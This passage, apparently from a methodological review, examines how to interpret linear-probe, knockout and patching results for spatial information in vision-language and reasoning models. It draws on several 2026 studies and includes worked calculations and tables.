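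In another experiment, Osaka and colleagues held the text fixed and varied whether the second question's tokens could attend to the image. They reran the first 64 tokens of each response under both conditions, then blocked the image for all tokens from the 65th on. Half of the comparisons used text that the model had originally written when the question's tokens could attend to the image, and the other half used text written without that access.

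| Access during the question when the text was written | Access during the question in the rerun | Accuracy without knockout | Accuracy with knockout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| No | No | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

The words are identical within each pair of rows, but the loss is more than twice as large when the question's tokens could not attend to the image. How much the model still needs the image therefore depends on the text's hidden states as well as its words. This suggests that keeping image information in the hidden states and rereading the image can substitute for each other.

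The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With 100 pictures, the 95 percent range for the difference between the first two losses is 1 to 15 points. The 33 percent accuracy in the last row is no better than always giving the same count. In 43 of the 67 errors in that row, the model wrote that the object from the first question was the only one in its quarter, so one recurring mistake accounts for much of the loss. When the question's tokens had no access to the image, a second model, InternVL3-14B, depended more on the image at the start of its response, but not at later points. Osaka and colleagues did not repeat the fixed-text experiment on that model.

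### Why zero loss does not mean the information is absent

Knockout blocks a path without removing the information. Even when blocking access to the image from the 65th token on does not lower accuracy, the image tokens still contain the scene, and the hidden states over the question and the first 64 tokens may contain it too. The result shows only that the model could reach the same accuracy without that path from that point on.

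If blocking a path leaves accuracy unchanged, the model may still have been using that path. When Salazar and colleagues had the model name objects in generated pictures, the answer came from the image tokens in every case. Yet blocking the last token from attending to the image did not reduce accuracy, because the states of the question tokens also contained the object's identity and the model used those instead. The researchers then gave the model an image of random noise, along with the question tokens' states from a run on the real picture, and it still named every object correctly.

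The formula for the four routes shows how this can hide a contribution. If rereading and keeping each supply half of the 1.75 signal, blocking the image leaves 0.875, and probe accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.81. But if the model then takes more from the question's states, the sum can return to 1.75 and accuracy stays at 0.96, even though rereading normally supplies half of the signal. Salazar and colleagues therefore distinguish knockout, which tests whether a path is necessary, from replacing states, which tests whether the model normally uses that path.

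A zero can also come from averaging or from a small sample. If five answers change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the loss is zero although ten answers depended on the image. Even if no answer changes in n independent examples, the true share of answers that would change could be as high as

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

at the upper end of a 95 percent interval. For 100 pictures that is 3.6 percent.

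### Copying from the written reasoning

If the reasoning already contains the answer, a probe after that point can succeed at almost any layer. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) show how probe scores vary by layer in this situation. They trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch on a table of invented entities and their attributes. In one task, the model had to name the entity with the highest or lowest value out of three or more. The model gave only the answer in one version of the task, and first wrote out each entity's value in the other.

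They then trained linear probes to predict the answer from each layer. In the version that answered directly, accuracy was low in the early layers and rose toward the last. In the version that reasoned in writing, accuracy was high at every layer. Pengmei and colleagues explain that the problem becomes much simpler once the written steps are in the context. Consistently high accuracy across layers is therefore a sign that the model may already have worked out much of the answer in its written steps.

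The case for copying is incomplete because the written steps list the values but not the winner. The model can copy the values, but it still has to compare them. It is also unclear where the probe was applied. Pengmei and colleagues describe the position as the final token of the query. If that token comes before the written steps, the model cannot have attended to them and must have found the answer before writing them. Partway through training, their models also gave many correct answers after incorrect steps, so a correct answer need not come from the text before it.

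Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, though across conversation turns instead of reasoning steps. For each of 80 images, they chose two facts and wrote an assistant's reply that stated only one. Then they made the image tokens unreadable and asked about each fact. The model could recover the stated fact from the text alone. For the unstated fact, the hidden states over the reply contained no reliable trace that helped it answer.

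This seems to conflict with the finding that models keep spatial relations throughout the question. The results probably differ because Salazar and colleagues' questions asked for the relation, while nothing in the reply required the unstated fact. If so, a model keeps what the current text requires, and when a relation becomes relevant only at a later step, the model has to get it from the image again.

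Models can also copy their earlier text when the image contradicts it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about a picture, replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". They call this sentence a probe, and their "probe accuracy" is the share of correct final answers after it, not the accuracy of a classifier reading hidden states. The models then continued from the new picture, the question and their old reasoning. Because they processed all of these together, the hidden states over the question could also reflect the new picture, and only the wording of the old reasoning still described the original one.

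On 800 pairs of pictures, mostly diagrams and maths problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered 88.8 percent correctly when it saw the second picture from the start, but only 34.1 percent after the swap. Accuracy was lower when Shi and colleagues left more of the old reasoning in place. For the version without long reasoning, accuracy fell much less, from 81.1 to 61.3 percent.

The models could still use the new picture, but they mostly relied on the reasoning they had already written. When a user asked the model to look again, accuracy rose to 85.4 percent, even with the old reasoning still in the context. In a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, doubling the attention weights on the image tokens raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6 to 54.8 percent.

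The same swap would work for a linear probe. Researchers could train the probe on ordinary runs, then apply it after replacing an image of a mug and a book with its mirror image. If the probe still outputs "left" when the mug is on the right, its late score on ordinary runs probably comes from the text. An output of "right" would suggest that the score comes from the image, either directly or through the model's hidden states for the question.

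### Relations computed when the question arrives

A probe can also recover a fact late because the model has only just computed it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that place objects in seven boxes and then add, remove or move some of them. Each text ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". One might expect the model to update its record of all the boxes as it reads, then look up Box 1 at the end.

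To test this, Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the last word. One predicted whether a given object was in the box the prompt asks about, and for objects mentioned in the text it reached nearly 90 percent accuracy, against 50 percent by chance. The other predicted which box each object was in, and stayed below 30 percent, against about 12 percent by chance. The final state therefore contains the answer to the question but not a full record of the boxes. Probes on the earlier sentences did not find updated box contents either. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the prompt specifies the box.

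Someone who trained only the first kind of probe could easily have taken its high score as evidence that the model tracks the boxes throughout. The second kind is also a useful control for spatial tasks. After a long description of a room, researchers can probe for relations that the question does not ask about. If probes can recover only the requested relation, the model probably computed it at the end.

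The model's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues predicted from their analysis of its internal workings that it marks an object as removed without tracking which box the object was removed from. They then wrote texts in which a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0, which has no hat. A model with an up-to-date record would still list the hat in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B omitted it in 84 percent of such cases.

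In Xu, Tiwari and Zhang's left/right task, information kept from before the reasoning cannot fully explain the high late probe scores. Four models had to say which side of a picture contained more red circles, among 8 to 12 partly hidden shapes per side. Linear probes predicted the correct side from one layer at five points, from just before the written reasoning to just before the answer. The probes were not consistently accurate at the first point, but they scored high in all four models by the last token of the reasoning.

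Since the answer was not reliably readable at the start, the models probably worked it out along the way. But by the last token, the text may already contain the two counts or the side, and the probe could succeed because the model copies either one. Replacing the counts and the side with a placeholder, as in the maze study, would remove that possibility. If the score stayed high, blocking the image from that point on would test whether the last token still depends on the model attending to the image again.

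## Why a probe score can fall during reasoning

In the mug-and-book example, probe accuracy falls from 0.96 at the end of the question to 0.70 just before the answer. If the model then names the wrong side in some scenes, a natural explanation is that it lost track of the mug while reasoning. The argument for that explanation has five steps:

1. The score fell by more than chance would explain.
2. The probe was a fair test at both stages.
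3. The model does not hold the relation at another position or in another form.
4. Therefore the model lost the relation.
5. The loss explains the model's wrong answers.

A probe's score may fall during reasoning because of the test set, for example if some runs drop out between the two stages being compared or if the set has only a few dozen scenes.

The score may also fall because of how the probe was trained. A probe trained on early states can fail on late ones because the model now stores the relation differently. Training a new probe on the late states avoids this problem, but 300 training scenes may be too few. All runs contain nearly the same text at the end of the question, but just before the answer, each run also contains its own reasoning. The late states therefore vary more for reasons unrelated to the mug, which makes the relation harder to find. If training the probe on 3,000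 scenes closes most of the gap between the early and late scores, the small training set caused most of the fall.

Even a fair linear probe tests only one position and one kind of readout. The relation may still be available at the question's tokens, as the value of the distractor C was in Kudo and colleagues' study. The late state may also encode the relation as a product of two other facts.

Saying that the model "lost" the relation also requires a definition of "lost." The picture and the question stay in the context, so the claim has to be that the model's later computation can no longer use the relation, and another probe can't establish that.

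Finally, the fall in probe score and the model's errors may have a common cause. A cluttered picture can make the spatial relation harder to read from the hidden states and the question harder to answer, without either effect causing the other.

### A grid world before and after reasoning

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in probe score during reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal in square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, with walls at six densities. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, one token per cell, including the walls, the goal and the model's position. The model reasoned in writing, gave one move, and received the updated grid. On average, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7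 percent on the largest.

Arghal and colleagues took hidden states from three layers just before and just after the reasoning. Both times they used the same three tokens, which mark the end of one message and the start of the next, so a change in score cannot be explained by the probe reading different tokens.

The probe receives the hidden states and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lies outside the grid. Running it on every cell produces a map. Arghal and colleagues report that on 11 × 11 grids, before the reasoning, a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled 75.7 percent of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1 percent. However, the chart on their conference poster shows 74.7 percent for the nonlinear probe at this grid size, and for the linear probe it shows 31.6 percent at this size and 39.1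 percent on 15 × 15 grids.

They infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But their linear probe could not have drawn a correct map from any hidden state. Its score for label c at the cell (x, y) has the form

score = W_c h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

The hidden state h affects the probe's scores only through W_c h, which is the same for every cell. If the agent moves from one corner to another, the score for "agent" can change only by the same amount in every cell. The probe would fail even if one direction in h gave the agent's column exactly and another gave its row. A fair linear test would predict the two coordinates directly, or use a separate classifier for each cell, as the Othello studies did for each square.

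### Which cells the late map gets wrong

The nonlinear probe's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 percent after the reasoning. The poster breaks this drop down by cell type. In the table, recall is the share of cells of a given type that the probe labels correctly, and precision is the share of the probe's labels for that type that are correct.

| Cell | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
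|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68% | 68% | 87% | 75% |
| Open | 81% | 51% | 74% | 72% |
| Agent | 85% | 55% | 21% | 5% |
| Goal | 83% | 56% | 15% | 4% |

The agent and the goal take up only two of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid. The figures are consistent with the rest being about half walls and half open space. If so, the probe misses about 18 more open cells after the reasoning than before, which is 15 percent of the grid and accounts for nearly all of the drop. The probe's recall for walls does not change.

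The precision figures show that, after the reasoning, the probe mislabelled most of those open cells as the agent or the goal. Before the reasoning, it labelled about four cells as the agent (0.85 / 0.21), and afterwards about eleven (0.55 / 0.05). For the goal, the number rose from five or six to about fourteen.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much spatial information survives. A probe that missed the agent and the goal but got everything else right would still score above 98 percent. Guessing "wall" for every cell, or "open" for every cell, gets about half of them right, so the late score of 60 percent is only about ten points above that baseline.

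How to interpret the fall depends on whether the late score comes from a new probe trained on the late states or from the early probe applied to them. Arghal and colleagues do not state which they used. They write that their map experiments use a probe for the states before reasoning unless they say otherwise, which suggests that they applied the early probe to the late states. To test for different information, the distance to the goal, they trained probes on the states from both stages. They have published their code, the trained probes and a set of saved hidden states, which should help others determine which probe produced the late map score.

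### Training at one stage and testing at another

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training a probe at each stage and testing every probe at every stage, always on held-out scenes. The results form a matrix in which the entry A(s, t) is the accuracy at stage t of a probe trained at stage s. Ordinary probe curves show only the diagonal, where s and t are the same.

The method comes from neuroscience, where it is called temporal generalization. *Properties and temporal dynamics of choice- and action-predictive signals*, a study of brain activity during memory decisions, credits it to King and Dehaene. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* describes the pattern that indicates a change of format, in which each of two decoders works at the moment it was trained on but not at the other's.

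A small calculation shows why the diagonal and the transferred scores are both needed. Suppose the side the mug is on moves the hidden state by m_t in one direction for "left" and by the same amount in the opposite direction for "right". The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the direction at stage t is at an angle θ to the one at stage s, a probe trained at s gets an accuracy at t of

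A(s, t) = Φ(m_t cos θ)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the given value, as before. At the end of the question m is 1.75, which gives 0.96. Here are three changes that each reduce the early probe's accuracy on the late states to 0.70:

- Weaker signal: the direction stays the same, but m falls to 0.525.
- New direction: m is still 1.75, but the direction has turned by 72.5 degrees, whose cosine is 0.30.
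- Common shift: m and the direction stay the same, but all late states have moved by 2 toward "left", wherever the mug is. The early probe now gets nearly all "left" scenes right but only 40 percent of the "right" ones, and the average is 0.70.

| Change | Early probe, early states | Early probe, late states | Late probe, early states | Late probe, late states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker signal | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
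| New direction | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Common shift | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Researchers who only apply the early probe to late-stage states would see its score fall from 0.96 to 0.70 whether the signal weakened, its direction changed, or all the states shifted together. The relation is harder to read at the late stage only if the signal weakened. Researchers can distinguish a change in direction from a common shift by subtracting each stage's average state before testing the early probe. Its score then returns to 0.96 if the states only shifted, and stays at 0.70 if the direction changed.

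Hidden states are likely to shift together from one reasoning step to the next. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) probes hidden states taken just before each new step in solutions to school maths problems, and finds that a linear probe can identify which step a state belongs to, almost perfectly for early steps even in shallow layers. If the direction that separates the steps overlaps with the direction for "left", a probe trained on one step and used on another will have its cut-off in the wrong place.

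The calculation assumes that the noise stays the same. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* states the same assumption for brain recordings, where a failure to transfer indicates a new format only if the noise is stable. If the late states vary much more than the early ones along the early probe's direction, because each run has written something different, that probe will fail even though the signal along that direction hasn't changed. In practice, the late probe also won't reach 0.96 on the early states, because with a weak signal and few training scenes it will find the direction only roughly.

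Real transfer matrices often fall between the clear cases. Mehrafarin and Konstas built one across their 25 reasoning tasks instead of across stages, testing each task's probe on the hidden states of every other task. The probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairs for both models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, well below the 0.836 that probes averaged on their own tasks. So the tasks share part of a format. They also found that for Qwen2.5-7B, transfer to questions about causes was poor even from other questions about causes. Several of these tasks are hard to probe even with a probe trained on the task itself. A transferred probe's score should therefore be compared with the score of a probe trained on the target, because otherwise a hard target will look like a change of format.

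For the grid world, the matrix needs only two probes and two sets of states. If a retrained nonlinear probe raised the late map's score back to 75 percent, the reported fall would reflect a change in how the map is encoded. If the score stayed at 60 percent, the three tokens would contain less recoverable information about the map than before.

### What those tokens carry after the reasoning

Even then, the model could still get the map by attending to the grid in the prompt.

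Arghal and colleagues interpret the fall as a reorganisation, in which the model turns from the layout of the grid to its next move. To test this, they trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from the states at the three tokens. It predicted all ten at once so that it could not work out later moves from its earlier guesses. The states after the reasoning gave better predictions of the next move than the states before it, but worse predictions of longer sequences. The figures differ between versions of the paper. In one, accuracy for the next move rises from 40.3 to 53.9 percent, while accuracy for the first four moves together falls from 13 to 9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for random guessing. In another, accuracy for the next move rises from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, and the accuracy curves for the early and late states cross at five moves.

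The rise in probe score for the next move fits a reorganisation, but the model has usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, and the late states may just copy it from the text. The early states have only a small advantage on longer sequences. The model also doesn't choose its fifth move until it has received four more prompts, so there is no reason to expect it to hold a plan for that move while giving the first.

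The late score for the next move is more useful as a check on the method. Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The model therefore has the move available, yet their decoder recovers it from the three tokens only 54 or 67 percent of the time. One likely reason is that the prompt asks for the move inside a short piece of structured text, so the model does not write it directly after those tokens. If a move the model is about to make can be this hard to decode, a poorly decoded map from the same tokens is weak evidence that the model has lost the map.

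The distance to the goal also stayed about as readable as before, even though the map decoded from the late states was worse. The linear probe's R² for distance rose from 0.42 to 0.47, and its average error fell from 3.40 to 3.13 steps. The nonlinear probe gave mixed results, with its average error improving from 3.16 to 2.67 steps but its R² dropping from 0.40 to 0.36. The distance depends on where the agent and the goal are and on the walls between them, so the late states still carry some information about the layout.

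### A fall across layers

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* draws a stronger conclusion from a fall in probe score across layers. The models in this study answered without any written reasoning, so its curves show changes within a single forward pass. The text problems were of three kinds: working out how two objects are related from a chain of statements about other pairs, tracking a heading through a series of turns, and computing a final position after moves, rotations and reflections. Each kind had 2,000 training and 200 test examples in each of English, Chinese and Arabic.

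As described earlier, probe scores for relations and positions drop toward the last layers. There is no such drop to explain for headings, because R² was about zero even at the best layer. The study describes the spatial representations as transient and only weakly integrated into the model's predictions.

A simpler explanation is the format of the questions. The models had to choose among options in random order and answer with a single token. If that token is an option's letter, the last layers have to produce a letter such as "B", which doesn't indicate whether the object is on the left because the order changes from question to question. The probe score could therefore fall even in a model that solved every problem, as it converts the relation into a letter. The study's patching results are consistent with this explanation, since replacing hidden states changed the answers most at layers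 14 to 18 and very little at the last layers. A probe for the chosen letter could test the explanation, as its score should rise through the layers where the score for the relation falls.

The evidence that the peak always comes in the middle is also weaker than it seems, because only two of the study's three models, both instruction-tuned, clearly show it. For the third, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the study's table lists layer 31 as the best for relations and positions in all three languages. That would be near the end of a 32-layer model, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so these entries cannot be right as printed.

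### Connecting the fall to the errors

Even if a careful study shows that a relation really is less readable late in the reasoning, the drop may be unrelated to the model's mistakes, because the answer may not depend on that stage.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the two things separately. They gave three models 100 problems each in bracket matching, logic and school arithmetic. Linear probes read the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. To find out how much a step matters, they put an error into it, deleted all later steps and recorded the model's margin, which is its score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one. The effect of the step is the loss of margin in percent:

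effect = 100 × (margin with intact steps − margin after the error) / |margin with intact steps|

An effect near 100 means that the error wipes out the model's preference for the correct answer. A negative effect means that the error makes the model more confident in it. These are the results for the logic problems:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Average effect of a step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 84.3 |
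| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | −52.5 |

The probes' scores are suspiciously similar for a model that depends heavily on its written steps and one that does better when those steps contain an error. The probes had to predict whether the final answer was "true" or "false", and Ye and colleagues give no baseline. If about 92 percent of the test labels were the same, probes that had learned nothing would also produce three nearly equal scores, much like the repeated 17.8 percent in the arithmetic study. Because the states from all steps are pooled, the scores also cannot show a rise or fall during the reasoning.

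In the bracket task, probes on Gemma predicted the number of open brackets with 82 percent accuracy, while the model itself scored zero. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the information it needs but fails to use it. However, the task asked which bracket comes next, and the number of open brackets does not determine whether it is round or square. Guessing among a few bracket types should also score above zero, so the model may have answered in a format the scoring did not accept.

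Their main finding is that steps lose influence after a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of the chain. If this held generally, a drop in probe score that came only after the horizon could explain few errors. But they define the horizon as the step with the largest average effect, so later effects are smaller by definition. In their table, only three of the nine combinations of model and task have a horizon in that range, and for Llama and DeepSeek on the logic problems it is the last of 16 steps. Ye and colleagues also point out that if deleting later steps has little effect, the model may not use them, or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

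In the grid world, Arghal and colleagues measured how many of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded from before the reasoning. The share ranged from 42 to 74 percent, depending on grid size. This suggests that many mistakes stem from an inaccurate map, though some of the moves would also be right on a map with the agent and the goal displaced at random. Because the map is inaccurate before the model starts to reason, the result does not support the idea that a loss of spatial information during reasoning causes the errors.

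They also tried patching, which replaces a hidden state during a run to see whether the output changes to match. Patching a single layer failed in all 456 cases. If the cases are independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.8 percent. The model may still use the map, because the states at other layers and over the grid's own tokens were unchanged and could have supplied it.

A late loss also cannot build up over a route, because the model gets a fresh picture of the grid before every move. It could only make the model's next move wrong. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing the late probe's errors on right and wrong moves. They would need to compare grids of the same size and wall density, because large and crowded grids make both the map and the moves worse.

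## When the probe finds the right relation and the answer is wrong

A probe may decode "left" from a model's hidden states while the model answers "right". One possible explanation is that the model perceived the relation correctly and erred later, when choosing its answer. Several studies from 2026 argue this for vision-language models.

Average scores support the conclusion less than they seem to. Suppose the probe is right on a share a of the scenes and the model on a smaller share m. The model is wrong on 1 − m of the scenes, and the probe can be wrong on at most 1 − a of them. The probe is therefore right on at least this share of the model's errors:

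(a − m) / (1 − m)

If the probe is right on 90 percent of scenes and the model on 55 percent, the probe must be right on at least 78 percent of the scenes the model gets wrong. If the model is instead right on 88 percent of scenes, that minimum drops to 17 percent, so the probe could be failing on most of the scenes the model gets wrong.

The probe's task is also easier than the model's. Researchers train the probe on the correct labels for a single question, whereas the model has to identify which relation the question is about and which word expresses it.

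### Point clouds with nothing to recognise

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) tested models on pictures without familiar objects, so a model cannot answer from knowledge of where mugs and books usually are. Each picture shows a blue and a red set of 30 to 60 points on a grey background. Both sets have the same pattern, but a program has shifted, rotated or resized one of them. The questions ask, for example, whether the sets are aligned or which way the red points should move to match the blue ones.

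Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 47 to 52 percent of the answers right, which is about chance. Untrained people scored 84 to 94 percent on seven of the eight kinds of question, and three leading commercial models scored 77 to 83 percent, so the questions are not too hard. The open models could also do the comparison when given the points as written coordinates. On the simplest version, with all points on one line, written coordinates raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy in naming the direction from 41 to 85 percent.

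Gazak and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell left from right from the hidden state at the model's answer position. At the last layer, the probes were 80 to 86 percent accurate in all four models tested, and accuracy was within a few points of this at every layer sampled. Removing the words "left" and "right" from the prompt changed accuracy by less than three points. This control is weaker than it looks, because the prompt contains the same two words whatever the picture shows, so they could not have revealed the label.

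The probe scores of 80 to 86 percent aren't directly comparable with the answer scores of 47 to 52 percent, because the probes cover only one kind of question and the answers cover every kind. But on the matching question about horizontal shifts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49 percent and LLaVA-NeXT 51 percent, so the gap is real. If the probe and answer scores came from the same pictures, then by the formula above the probe would be right on at least 60 percent of the questions the model got wrong.

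Correcting for a bias toward one word would not fix the wrong answers in the models Gazak and colleagues tested before fine-tuning. Open models often gave the same answer to everything, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 of one set of rotation questions. Such a preference could hide output scores that still follow the relation, but averaging across questions removes its effect. Let s be the part of the score difference that favours the correct word, and o a constant preference for "left". The correct word then leads by s + o when the answer is "left" and by s − o when it is "right", so with equally many of each, the average lead is s. Gazak and colleagues found an average lead of zero or below, which means the output scores barely reflect the relation.

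### Rotation may be a failure of perception

Gazak and colleagues also probed image encoders on their own. These probes identified the direction of the change with an average accuracy of 83 to 85 percent, but accuracy was 97 to 100 percent for shifts and changes of size and only 57 to 78 percent for rotation. The probes inside the language model tested only left against right, so they do not show whether rotation is also harder to decode there.

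Training also failed to fix the rotation errors. After 1,000 rotation examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the direction correctly only 51 percent of the time. After training on all question types, it correctly identified in every test case whether a rotated set was out of line, but still could not identify which way to turn it.

Gazak and colleagues nevertheless call rotation a readout failure. They point out that people can do the task, and that in one version people's estimates of the angle correlate at 0.69 with the true angle. This shows that the pictures contain the information, but the models may still fail to encode it. For rotation, we therefore can't infer that the fault lies after perception, because that inference requires the information to be readable from the model's activations.

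Elsewhere, they classify most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's constant answers as perceptual failures. When they sampled the model's words more randomly, it stopped repeating one answer, but its average accuracy rose by only two points. That test cannot show whether the model perceived the relation either, because random sampling reveals only which answers already have high output scores. For left and right, the classification conflicts with their own probe results.

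### Which layers training has to change

Fine-tuning is a separate way to test where the error arises. Gazak and colleagues trained different layers of the language model on 1,000 examples and compared the effects. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights frozen.

Training only the last five layers gave −3 to 17 percent of the improvement from training the whole language model. Training only the earlier layers gave 96 to 102 percent in three models. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it worked better than training everything, reaching 70.8 percent accuracy instead of 64.6. The image encoder did not need to change. When Gazak and colleagues trained it together with the language model and then undid the encoder's changes, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points.

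The encoder's features were therefore good enough for the questions the models learned to answer. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models encode the relation but do not carry it through to the answer, though two of their results suggest that this explanation is too simple.

First, the layers that had to change include those where the model takes in information from the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the question's tokens attend to the image mostly in layers 7 to 18, which are all in the earlier group. Training may have improved how the model gathers this information, and whether that counts as perception is a matter of definition.

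Second, three of the four fine-tuned models chose the correct word of a pair 92 to 98 percent of the time. A model's output scores are a linear function of its last hidden state, after rescaling, so a linear readout of that state did better after training than the probes did before it, when they reached 80 to 86 percent. The test questions differ somewhat, since the questions after training also cover vertical shifts, but training seems to have made the relation easier to read as well as connecting it to the answer.

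### A fault in the readout alone

A fault that does lie in the last step behaves differently. In some multiple-choice tests, evaluators add "Let me think step by step." to a question and then compare the model's scores for the option letters immediately, without letting it write any reasoning. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, examined this shortcut on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways, two of them both with and without the phrase:

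| How the answer was obtained | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the option letters | 80.8% | 45.5% |
| Linear probe on the same hidden state | 84.3% | 78.9% |
| The model writes its reasoning, then answers | – | 75.2% |

With the phrase added, the model was about to write a word such as "First" or "Let", and its scores for the option letters meant little. When Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options, the model still picked the first option 94 percent of the time. The hidden state contained the answer, and the model could give it a few sentences later.

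Here, retraining only the final output step raised accuracy from 45.5 to 70.9 percent. In *Sophon*, the same kind of retraining achieved only 10 to 19 percent of the possible improvement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the failure on point clouds must begin earlier in the model.

On another benchmark, MMBench, the phrase instead raised the same model's accuracy from 93.3 to 99.1 percent. But a gap between a probe's result and the model's answer is hard to interpret unless researchers take the answer when the model is ready to give one. In a study of reasoning steps, most of the hidden states come from points where the model is not yet ready to answer.

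### Probes tested only on wrong answers

Testing the probe only on scenes that the model gets wrong avoids the problem with averages. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* does this for one kind of error. A model is shown two objects and correctly chooses "left" over "right", whichever option is listed first. When the question adds "behind" as a third option, the model chooses "behind" in all six orders.

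Seven of the study's nine models produced extreme cases of this pattern, 55 in all. In each case, the model got every scene right with two options, but adding a particular third word lowered the share of scenes it got right in every order of the options by at least 80 percentage points.

For each model, the researchers trained a four-way linear probe on hidden states from questions the model answered correctly. They then tested it on states from different scenes, where the model had wrongly chosen the added word. The probes identified the true relation with an average accuracy of 0.998. With a blank picture and the same prompts, accuracy dropped to 0.137, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

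Training the probe on correct answers and testing it on wrong ones also shows whether it reads the true relation or the model's answer. The two are always the same in the training examples, so the probe could have learned to read either. Because they always differ in the test examples, a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would have been wrong every time.

The study describes this as a test of whether the model retains the information, and leaves open whether the model uses it. The near-perfect score applies only to selected cases in which the model had already shown it could distinguish "left" from "right". The scenes are simple, and the probes were more than 92 percent accurate after the first layer. A crude feature, such as one object's position in the frame, may be enough to separate the four relations.

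To test whether any third option would cause the error, the researchers replaced the added spatial word with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern". Accuracy fell by 17 points on average, compared with 98 points for the spatial words, and the models almost never chose the irrelevant word. So the meaning of the added word matters, and the researchers conclude that models tend to choose some spatial words whatever the picture shows.

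Alternatively, the model may apply the word differently from the program that labelled the scenes. When there were still only two options, replacing the wrong one with the added word cut accuracy from 100 to 16 percent. The model could choose "left" over "right" but usually not over "behind". It might, for instance, treat whichever object is higher in the picture as behind the other. A probe that learns the program's labels would still separate the four relations perfectly. Training only the language model, on preferences between right and wrong answers, largely fixed the errors, but it could have worked by weakening the attraction or by correcting how the model uses the word.

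### Familiar counts that take over

In those cases, the true relation stayed readable from almost the first layer to the last. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, describe errors in which a familiar fact replaces the true one. They showed models pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

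The probes were small neural networks, one per layer, that predicted a count from 1 to 9. In about half of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar count, a probe in the middle layers gave the true count a probability above 50 percent before the familiar count overtook it. For the 7B model, the share was 62.5 percent. These results support the claim that the model had the right count and then switched to the familiar one, but only for about half to two thirds of these errors. It would be useful to compare these shares with how often a count that is neither true nor familiar passes the same test at one of the layers.

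Zhou and colleagues also measured whether the model's answer changes along with the probe's reading. For each pair, they subtracted the probe's score for the normal picture from its score for the edited one, and did the same with the model's output scores. In the middle layers of the 3B model, the first difference hardly predicted the second, with a slope of 0.12, but in the last third of the layers the slope was 0.88. A strong link is expected near the end, because the model computes its output from the last state. The weak link in the middle is more informative, because the probes could already read the count there.

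### When the model writes before it answers

The models discussed so far answered without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning adds another source of error, since a model may state a false relation and then rely on it. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) compared seventeen models on thirteen spatial benchmarks and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about three points on average. Seven of eight models with extra training in reasoning scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were built from.

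The effect is not universal. For five GPT models, the difference ranged from 0.5 points in favour of reasoning to 1.2 points against it. But reasoning made some models more likely to invent things. Kancheti and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 43 percent when it reasoned first.

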